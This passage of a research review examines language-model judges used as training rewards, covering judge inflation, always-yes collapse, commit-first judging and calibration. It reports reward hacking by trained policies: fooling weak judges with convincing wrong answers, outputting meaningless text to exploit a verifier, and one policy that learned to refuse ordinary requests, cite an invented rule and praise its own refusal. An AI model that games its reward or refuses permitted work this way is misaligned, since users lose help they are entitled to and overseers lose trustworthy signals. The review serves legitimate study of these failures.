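| Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
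| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Answer key | – | 33% → 32% | – |

The run with OLMo 2 1B ended with a gap of 98 points, well above the limit of 67 suggested by its starting accuracy of 33%. That limit therefore can't be relied on when training damages the policy.

The accepted errors were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the solution 0.82.

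Judges with a higher AUROC at the start generally ended up accepting fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges also ended up accepting fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family. Size was a poor predictor across families, since OLMo 2 7B did much worse than Qwen2.5 7B.

Training on the answer key produced only modest gains, as in Zhou's study. In a larger test on 500 problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance. Flat accuracy can be attributed to the judge only for the larger policy, because the smaller one may not have improved even with the answer key. Drops in accuracy are stronger evidence against the weak judges, because training on the answer key caused no comparable loss.

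The measured gain in accuracy also depends on how the policy generates answers. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled answers at random, but when it always chose the most likely token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy sample its most likely answers more often. That is useful to someone who draws a single random sample, but it isn't evidence that the policy has learned to solve many new problems.

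### Accuracy that rises before it falls

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a clearer initial benefit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on hard competition-style maths, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight sampled verdicts that accepted the policy's answer.

The policy's accuracy began slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and peaked at 72.6%. A policy can therefore become more accurate than the judge used to train it. After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the example with a falling β. Training with the answer key reached 77.3% accuracy.

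Kenton and colleagues then trained the policy to also act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Slower training could partly explain why accuracy held up for longer, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The critic could also fool the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words.

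### Selecting convincing programs

Best-of-N also optimizes against the judge, though without training, by favouring answers the judge scores highly. Drawing more samples can't remove errors that the judge consistently accepts. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem with reasoning on, and judged them itself. The system picked one accepted program at random, and hidden unit tests checked it.

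As the number of candidates increased from one to 16, the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the judge's approval of them rose from about 47% to 88%. The gap between the judge's approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 points to 58.8.

This gain is smaller than the judge's overall error rates would suggest. In a related test, the judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to every problem, and the model had a 27% chance of solving each one, an accepted program would be correct about 42% of the time. But a model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, leaving no correct program to pick. The judge may also be better at recognizing easy problems than at comparing programs for the same problem.

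Larger judges reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it. When Qwen3 8B judged the same programs, the gap with 16 candidates was still 37.8 points. Changing the prompt could affect the gap more than changing the judge. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of +72 points with lenient instructions and −11 points with strict instructions, under which it rejected many correct programs.

### Judges that do better on tests

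A natural response is to use a more accurate judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before grading with judges that grade immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate a stronger judge, then used their probability-weighted grades as rewards for following general instructions. Policies trained with judges that graded immediately earned ever higher rewards but eventually got worse grades from the stronger judge. Larger judges delayed this decline, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it.

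Policies trained with reasoning judges also got high grades from the stronger judge. But Liu, Yu and colleagues read the most successful policy's responses and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The same strategy worked on a popular public benchmark with a different judge. A high grade from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of real improvement, even when that judge is stronger and was not used in training.

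*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier task, in which the verifier is given the correct answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Programs with fixed matching rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some correct ones written in unfamiliar formats. Language models recognized more of these correct answers, and adding a language model to the rules could improve training.

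However, a verifier that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to be more accurate was easier to exploit. The policy learned to earn rewards by outputting a single bracket or meaningless text. A different verifier, trained to give its verdict directly without reasoning, resisted exploitation well. Reasoning judges had the advantage in the other study, but they were judging open-ended responses, which is much harder than matching an answer to a key. Both studies found that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how a judge will behave once a policy is trained to raise the judge's score. Wang's correlation with AUROC is consistent with this, because it covers only untrained judges that all used the same prompt.

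### Making the judge answer first

In the most effective remedy that Zhou tested, the judge sees the policy's answer but must write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two. It accepts the policy's answer only if they match.

Qwen3 4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when it was only told to work the problem out for itself, but accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Its committed answer was right 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, also made to commit first, accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

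This helps because a judge whose answer does not depend on the policy's can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of them, so the limit is about 7%. The false-positive rate under the earlier instruction was 71.9%, far above that limit, so the judge's supposed recalculation must have been influenced by the answer it was checking.

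Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem enforces this independence. Qwen3 4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set. When Zhou used this version as the reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three runs. Although this prevented inflation, the policy's accuracy did not improve.

These results come from an unusually favourable setting. The judge could work out the right answer by reasoning, while the policy had to answer without its usual reasoning. A system with such a judge could return the judge's own answer instead. In the experiments with Gemma, the ordinary judge also had only 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason. Some of that improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens and reasoning.

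Committing first helps little when the judge can't solve the problem. On the programming problems with 16 candidates, it reduced Qwen3 8B's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but increased Qwen3 1.7B's from 58.8 to 63.7. The method also needs answers that can be matched, which is easy with numbers but harder with essays, because two good essays can have little in common.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in 12 rounds, with the two highest-scoring programs from each round guiding the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests:

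| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge commits first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, which merged intervals that did not touch, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem because that solution was correct. But the judge solved this task in only one of three separate attempts, and it wrote just one solution before scoring began, so another run could have gone much worse.

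On the second task, the judge's solution accepted some badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well. In one run, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution.

A cheaper judge can be the better choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. When it was the judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, even though it did not commit to its own answer first. Gozel advises having a judge solve a few tasks from the intended domain and checking its solutions against hidden tests before relying on it. This check cost pennies in the study. Gozel also examined 24 relevant default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none required the judge to commit first. Nine instructed the judge to work through the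 problem with the answer in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's experiment.

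## What happens when training also changes the judge?

When the policy and the judge share weights, training can raise the reward by making the judge give the same answers higher scores instead of improving the answers. Without safeguards, this can leave a model much worse at its task than before training. Freezing the judge keeps its scoring fixed, but the scores become less reliable as the policy's answers change. Most of the successful methods, whether or not they freeze the judge, add outside information such as labelled answers or another model's scores.

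### A second way to raise the reward

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.3 and scores that answer 0.8. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer, which it scores 0.6. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the model always gave the correct answer, the mean reward would rise to 0.80. If it instead scored every answer 1, without changing how often it gives each answer, the mean reward would rise to 1.00, but the model would still be right only 30% of the time.

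The mean reward is the sum over answers of P(answer) × score(answer). If both factors depend on the same weights, the product rule splits its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, into two terms:

gradient = sum of score × (gradient of P) + sum of P × (gradient of score)

The first term changes the answers and the second changes the judge. With a frozen judge, the second term is zero.

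The second term can easily be the larger one. Suppose one weight controls the log-odds of writing the correct answer, and another adds the same amount to the log-odds of "True" for both answers. In the example, the mean reward rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.042 for the first weight and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216 for the second. Making the judge more lenient therefore raises the reward about five times as fast as improving the answers. This ratio is only illustrative, because real networks don't separate the two effects so neatly.

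Standard policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, compute only the first term because they treat each score as a fixed number. GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so an equal rise in every score gives no advantage. The judge still changes, because each update alters weights that it also uses, and nothing in the first term corrects this drift. The second term returns if training also reinforces the judge's verdict tokens. Since "Yes" always brings more reward than "No", training then makes "Yes" more likely regardless of the answer being judged.

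*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compares the two kinds of update using self-certainty, the confidence measure described earlier. Training was stable when self-certainty was used as a policy-gradient reward. Training by differentiating the score itself raised accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed.

If the judge accepts everything, the reward also no longer favors one answer over another. In the example, with β = 0.1, the best policy under the usual penalized objective would give the correct answer a probability of 76%, up from 30%. If both answers score 1, the best policy is the starting policy, and the probability stays at 30%.

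### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse. It occurred in the shared-weights version of their checklist experiments, where the model's own "Yes" and "No" votes decided whether an answer passed each item. An answer that passed every item received a reward of 1, and any other answer received a smaller reward proportional to the share of items it passed.

After 400 steps of training on this reward without safeguards, the shared model's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers give two reasons why a shared judge is prone to this. A model is likely to overrate the answers it generates most readily, and an objective that rewards high scores does so whether they come from better answers or a more lenient judge.

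The fall in IFEval doesn't directly measure leniency. Rescoring the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, as Zhou did, would show how much of a rise in reward came from the answers and how much from the judge. Leniency alone also can't explain why a model gets worse, because GRPO would stop changing the policy if all the rewards were exactly equal. GRPO may have magnified the few differences that remained between scores. The training also had no penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model.

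### Stabilizing a shared judge

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards:

- **Labelled examples.** The model also practises judging on a fixed set of answers with known labels for each checklist item, and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.
- **Replayed answers.** The model's recent answers join the judge's training data, labelled by its own votes. At least 75% "Yes" makes an item a positive example and at most 37.5% makes it a negative one. With eight votes, that means six or more for a positive and three or fewer for a negative.
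- **A penalty on "Yes" votes.** If an answer fails any item on its checklist, training lowers the probability of the "Yes" votes it received.

Replay trains the judge on the kind of answers it currently scores, but it can also train the judge on its own mistakes. If six of eight votes wrongly accept an item, that item becomes a positive training example. The labelled set provides a check that does not depend on the judge's votes.

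The penalty comes from asking a different question: how should the scores change to make good answers more likely? If the policy is the best one under the penalized objective, the gradient of a good answer's log-probability is, on average,

(1/β) × (average gradient of score over good answers − average gradient of score over the policy's answers)

Raising every score equally adds the same amount to both averages, so their difference doesn't change. The penalty approximates the subtracted average, using only answers that failed. The approximation is rough because the published rule applies to every "Yes" in a failed answer. If an answer meets four of its five requirements, the penalty also pushes down the four correct "Yes" verdicts. That may be why a smaller penalty worked better.

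These are the results after 100 training steps, each row making one more change:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Replayed answers added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes per item | 77.0% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each row's improvement amounts to only four or five prompts. The total gain of 3.1 points is more convincing than any single change's contribution. All four trained versions used labelled examples and a penalty, so the comparison can't show whether either alone would prevent collapse. They also trained for only a quarter as long as the run that fell to 55.1%, so it's unclear whether the safeguards would still prevent collapse over 400 steps.

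Larger external judges did much better, though the runs differed in length:

| Source of reward | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judge, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared judge, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| Frozen 20-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 84.2% |
| Frozen 120-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-checking program | 500 | 88.9% |

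Training length probably explains only part of the gap. By step 200, the policy trained with each of the two large judges was already within two points of its final scores.

The stabilized shared judge beat the frozen copy of the starting policy, but it also learned from labelled examples. A fairer comparison would train the copy on the same labels before freezing it. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the labels produced the whole gain and that sharing weights only saved memory.

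### Comparing self-evaluations with results

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested another safeguard on models that act as agents in text games. Their method is called MISE. In the main task, the agent explores a simulated house, collects ingredients and cooks a meal. The game awards points for only a few actions, such as chopping a tomato, and none for useful preparation such as picking up the knife.

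To fill these gaps, the model reads the record of a whole game and marks each of its own actions "Good" or "Bad". Each action then gets an added reward of 1 or −1, based on the verdict rather than on token probabilities. A separate calibration reward compares the share of actions marked "Good" with the share of available points the model earned. This reward is 1 if the two shares are within 0.1 and falls steadily to −1 as the difference grows to 0.6.

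Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with and without each part:

| Training reward | Task completion, training games | Task completion, new games | Accuracy of self-evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game points | 27.9% | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Game points and self-evaluation | 28.5% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| Game points, self-evaluation and calibration | 34.7% | 28.9% | 72.3% |

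Without the calibration reward, adding self-evaluation improved completion by only about one point over training on the game's score alone. The model rated as many as 60% of its actions as good, more than with the calibration reward, although it completed less of the task. Adding the calibration reward improved completion on new games by 1.3 to 6.4 points in all eight combinations of model and task where the agent could complete anything.

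Much of the overconfidence seems to have come from the agent taking more of the actions it already overrated. The original model approved of checking its inventory 81% of the time, although this rarely helps it make progress towards the meal. Inventory checks rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training on uncalibrated self-evaluations, while the accuracy of its verdicts on a fixed set of hand-labelled actions fell by only 1.4 points. With calibration, inventory checks still rose to 14.3%.

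The calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule, which would give the highest average reward when each stated probability is accurate. An agent that earns half the points could get the full calibration reward by marking a random half of its actions "Good". The method also needs an outside measure of success, the game's score, even though nobody labels individual actions.

### Freezing, refreshing or training jointly

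The cleanest comparison of a frozen judge with a shared one comes from image generation. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) used a model that can create images and answer questions about them. The reward was the model's logit for "Yes" when asked whether an image matched the prompt. Both versions trained the same weights with GRPO and blocked gradients through the score. They differed only in whether the judge used the original weights or the ones being trained.

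The shared judge deteriorated even though training omitted the second gradient term. Its AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.81 to 0.63, so it had become worse at ranking them, whether or not it had also become more lenient. Most of the damage to the policy's images occurred even with the frozen judge, since scores on the image benchmark GenEval fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Training could still lead the policy to produce images that the frozen judge overrated, as happened with text in the experiments on convincing wrong answers.

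Freezing the judge also made it out of date. Chen and Pan compared its scores with those of three outside models that predict human preferences. On the policy's current images, the rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. A frozen judge can therefore stay accurate on old examples while becoming much less reliable on new ones.

They then updated the judge every 2,000 steps, using the policy's latest images and the judge's own labels for them. Agreement with the outside models recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth, so new images did not stop the decline when the judge labeled them itself.

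A small amount of outside scoring worked much better. Chen and Pan let the judge change for 250 steps, froze it, and had the outside models score about one image in 16. The GenEval score reached 54.4%, compared with 49.5% before training and 44.9% with the frozen judge alone. It rose to 60.2% when they also scored noisy versions of each image and chose which images to send to the outside models. Having a separate language model judge every image gave 56.0%.

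The self-certainty experiments gave stronger evidence in favour of a changing scorer. With a frozen scorer, the policy learned around step 100 to append an already-solved problem to its answer, which raised its confidence score while accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed with the policy, training stayed stable. But self-certainty comes directly from the probabilities of the text being written, so this result may not apply to a judge that reads a finished answer and decides whether it is true.

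Updating a judge between rounds can make it more lenient without making it rank worse. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the self-rewarding method by having Llama 3 8B also compare its own judgments and train on the ones it preferred. After two rounds, its average grade for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The comparison step had become biased toward high grades, choosing the higher of two differing grades 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Yet the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers was 57.4% after four rounds, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. The judge had also started giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole numbers, so it could still separate answers near the top of the scale.

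Another option is to keep updating a judge that has its own weights. *J-Zero* (2026) credits such a judge with sustaining improvement longer than a frozen one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found it critical to train the judge on the policy's own solutions, using problems where the judge's verdicts could be checked. Separate weights stop policy updates from altering the judge, but a changing reward can still make training less stable. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason for freezing its judge.

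In joint training, one model learns to answer and to judge in the same run. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) uses a single GRPO objective to train an agent's actions and the guidance it writes for itself. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the main danger is that a policy and judge that adapt only to each other will settle on shared shortcuts.

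*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by mixing three kinds of training data. The first was maths and coding problems whose answers could be checked. The second was sets of responses with a known preference ranking, which trained the model as a judge by rewarding it more the closer its own ranking came to the known one. The third was open-ended instructions, for which the model wrote several responses and graded them itself. Training left out this third kind for the first 100 steps, so the model learned to judge before its grades counted as rewards.

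Qwen2.5 7B trained jointly in this way scored 44.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2% when trained with a separate frozen judge. Lu and colleagues had trained that judge on the same kind of preference data, so labels alone can't explain the difference. The joint model also averaged higher on maths, at 35.7% compared with 32.7%. But with Qwen3 8B, the two methods were almost equal on maths, at 39.6% and 39.8%.

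Preference labels were essential to making the model a good judge. A model trained without them scored 62.4% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for the separate judge. A version trained on preference labels and self-graded instructions, but no checkable problems, scored 84.7%, so grading its own answers did not ruin the judge when labels were present. The study's best-known figure, 85.2%, is weaker evidence for self-reward than it appears, because that model trained on preferences and checkable problems but no self-graded instructions.

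## Does this training make the model's truth judgments less calibrated?

It probably does, but the evidence is mostly indirect. None of the studies cited here measured the calibration of P(True) before and after training a model on its own truth judgments, although such a study may exist. In related experiments, reinforcement learning tended to leave confidence scores close to 0 or 1, but in a few cases rewarding confidence improved calibration. How easy the damage is to repair depends on how training changed the scores.

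### Three kinds of damage

Scores can drift upward while keeping their order. Temperature scaling can often correct this drift by dividing every score's log-odds by a constant T, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With T = 2.5, a score of 0.97 (log-odds 3.48) becomes 0.80 (log-odds 1.39), and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.71.

Temperature scaling can't fix every drift, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. If training adds 2 to all the log-odds, an answer that should score 0.30 scores 0.76, and no temperature will bring it below 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this shift, because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and then adds another. Both methods need some labelled answers.

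In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, but they also rewarded it for claiming without proof that a statement follows. In ten runs, the model ended up making this claim about most statements that did not follow. A probe fitted to the model's activations before training still separated statements that followed from those that did not, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the probe's scores had drifted so far that the original cut-off misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow. A new cut-off would fix most of these errors. However, the probe reads activations, and the ranking of statements could be preserved there but lost in P(True).

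Scores can also bunch so close to 1 that software records them as ties, and no later correction can separate tied answers. A model's probabilities approach 1 without reaching it, but the 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so it stores both 0.999 and 0.9999 as 1. The rescaled score is also exactly 1 if a service returns only the twenty most likely tokens and "No" is not among them.

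The last kind of damage needs no change in the judge at all. Suppose a frozen judge gives every answer a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. The policy writes 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after, and 500 are right each time, but training has taught it to write more convincing errors:

| | Right answers scored 0.9 | Wrong answers scored 0.9 | Share right at 0.9 | Share right at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
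| Before training | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| After training | 450 | 300 | 60% | 20% |

The judge would still give each answer the same score as before, but its calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.25 and its AUROC has fallen from 0.90 to 0.65. Answers scored 0.9 are now correct 60% of the time, and answers scored 0.1 are correct 20% of the time. Adjusting the scores to match these rates, using fresh labels, would fix the calibration but not the AUROC, and the adjustment would go out of date as the policy kept changing.

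A score can understate as well as overstate the chance that an answer is right. If the policy instead improved to 80% accuracy and the judge's error rates stayed the same, answers scored 0.9 would be right 97% of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, that a reward should stay calibrated as the policy changes.

### The closest direct evidence

The experiments with frozen judges come closest to showing this last kind of damage. In one of Zhou's runs, about 28% of the answers that the original judge accepted were right before training, and about 21% afterwards. The later figure is barely above the policy's overall accuracy, so the judge's acceptance had become almost no evidence that an answer was right. Wang's experiments come closer still, because the reward was a P(Yes) that was roughly calibrated when training began. With weak judges, approval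 rose while accuracy fell. Neither result is a measurement of calibration error, but scores can't stay calibrated if they rise while accuracy falls.

There is less evidence about judges that change during training. Always-yes collapse is an extreme form of upward drift, and Yao and colleagues found that agents trained on their own verdicts approved too many of their own actions. Those studies counted verdicts, so they don't show whether answers given a 0.8 probability of being true were still true 80% of the time.

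He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, where they trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles, using each model's own verdict on its answers as the reward. The share of rewards that matched the true result dropped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising. However, a share of 0.5 is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, since a judge that accepts every answer reaches it when half the answers are right. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check.

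In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at the technical reports and model cards of nine major model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They note that the earlier GPT-4 report did show how training on human feedback affected calibration.

### Rewards for preferred or correct answers

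Everything in this part is indirect evidence, because the rewards came from human preferences or answer keys.

The most hopeful early result comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who briefly examined a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. The model's probabilities looked badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. So most of the miscalibration in that model came from a change that preserved the order of the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

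Training has become much more intensive since then, and much of it now rewards correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on maths problems, rewarding only correctness, and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

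Ma and colleagues also measured overconfidence by including only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, since ordinary calibration error can fall just because a model gets more answers right. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. It's unclear which kind of confidence they plotted. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, but that product would be far below 0.88 for a long solution.

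The paper's theoretical explanation is partly right. A reward for correctness doesn't encourage the model to spread its probability over several answers, so training can concentrate it on one, and often does. But the paper goes too far in stating that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution, because a policy that splits its probability between two correct solutions earns the same reward.

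### Yes/No scores under three training methods

*Know When You're Wrong* tested truth judgments themselves. It trained Qwen3 4B with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, each on the same data from seven benchmarks. In some examples, the model had to judge an answer. All three methods used labels, so the model learned from correct verdicts rather than from its own judgments of its answers.

On three of the benchmarks the score was the rescaled P(Yes) for the model's own answer. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error:

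| Training | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.773, 0.069 | 0.829, 0.255 | 0.863, 0.158 |
| GRPO | 0.799, 0.052 | 0.869, 0.191 | 0.886, 0.150 |
| DPO | 0.629, 0.047 | 0.851, 0.172 | 0.850, 0.123 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.897, 0.030 | 0.908, 0.050 | 0.924, 0.066 |

GRPO improved both measures on all three benchmarks. DPO also lowered calibration error, but it made the ranking much worse on GSM8K. Average calibration error over all seven benchmarks fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO. The paper's abstract says GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but these numbers don't support that for GRPO. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how well calibrated it was before that.

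The paper attributes the lower calibration errors to higher accuracy. That can't explain the GRPO result on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.4%. The judge became less lenient during training, with its mean P(Yes) across the paper's ten score groups falling from 0.72 to 0.50. Rewarding a policy for its own "Yes" verdicts would not push it to become stricter in this way.

The scores remained extreme, however. After GRPO, four of the ten TriviaQA groups had an average score of 0.000, although 14% to 30% of their answers were right. Another four had an average of 1.000, with 79% to 96% right. The reward explains this. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model says "Yes" with probability q. If it earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, its average reward is

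0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The penalty for moving away from the original model could hold q back, but at the paper's setting of β = 0.001 the best policy multiplies the original odds of "Yes" by e^400. Training stops long before that, but the penalty is clearly too weak to keep the scores moderate. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, favours q = 0.7, because its loss is lowest when P(Yes) matches the true frequency.

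The GSM8K results show how bunching can harm a ranking. In both the released model and the DPO model, nine of the ten groups had an average score that rounded to 1.000. In the released model, accuracy still rose from 84% to 99% across those nine groups, so tiny differences in score were highly informative about accuracy. After DPO, accuracy was between 93% and 98% in all nine groups, with no steady rise. Temperature scaling could spread out the released model's scores and keep a useful order, but it would do little for the DPO model.

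Supervised fine-tuning restored most of the lost calibration. On TriviaQA, the average score then ranged from 0.12 in the lowest group, where 5% of answers were right, to 0.94 in the highest, where 98% were right. AUROC also rose, which rescaling the scores could not have achieved, so the model had learned to judge better. The fine-tuning used 5,000 examples per task from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so it may work less well on other data. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions sampled from the model raised it to 94.6%.

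Fine-tuning made cut-offs useful again. In one experiment, the system answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only if P(Yes) was below a cut-off. With the released model, moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay in between. With the fine-tuned model, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a cut-off of 0.7, this model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

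### Confidence read after reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study, measured a different probability: the one a model gives to its final choice, such as "B" or "Unsafe". They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples per task. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

| Model | Calibration error, original | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO | Accuracy, original | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
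|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |

GRPO again lowered calibration error, but by less than it raised accuracy, so the scores had not become more moderate. The GRPO models reasoned before choosing, while the supervised fine-tuned models answered immediately, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

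Reasoning may be the more important difference. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, at least 94% of the final choices had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to favour. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that reached the opposite conclusion. The model switched its choice 92% to 100% of the time, and was still almost certain. The final token restated the conclusion of the reasoning, and a judge's verdict after written reasoning seems to do the same.

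A penalty for moving away from the original model can't help calibration much, because the original is already overconfident. For the smallest model, adding this penalty reduced calibration error only from 0.244 to 0.231.

Correcting the models' probabilities after training worked unevenly. Yaldiz and colleagues used labelled content-moderation examples to fit two corrections to the GRPO models, Platt scaling and isotonic regression (which can fit any rising curve). On new examples from the same dataset, isotonic regression reduced calibration error from 0.107–0.122 to 0.041–0.049. Platt scaling reduced it less, and made no difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a second moderation dataset, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.135 to 0.016 for the largest model, but only from 0.122 to 0.110 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

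A correction could not restore a lost ranking either. On the first dataset, GRPO lowered the smallest model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.57, although it raised the AUROC of the two larger models.

### Rewarding confidence can improve calibration

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result in the other direction. Its method, RLSF, uses no labels. A frozen model writes ten solutions to each question, and each solution is scored by the model's confidence in its final answer. To compute this score, RLSF takes the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up at each token of the answer, then averages these gaps. The score measures confidence in generating the answer, and the model is never asked whether the answer is true.

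The method ranks the solutions by this score and trains the model on the ranking. It does so either with DPO or by fitting a reward model and then using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the calibration errors on the answer tokens:

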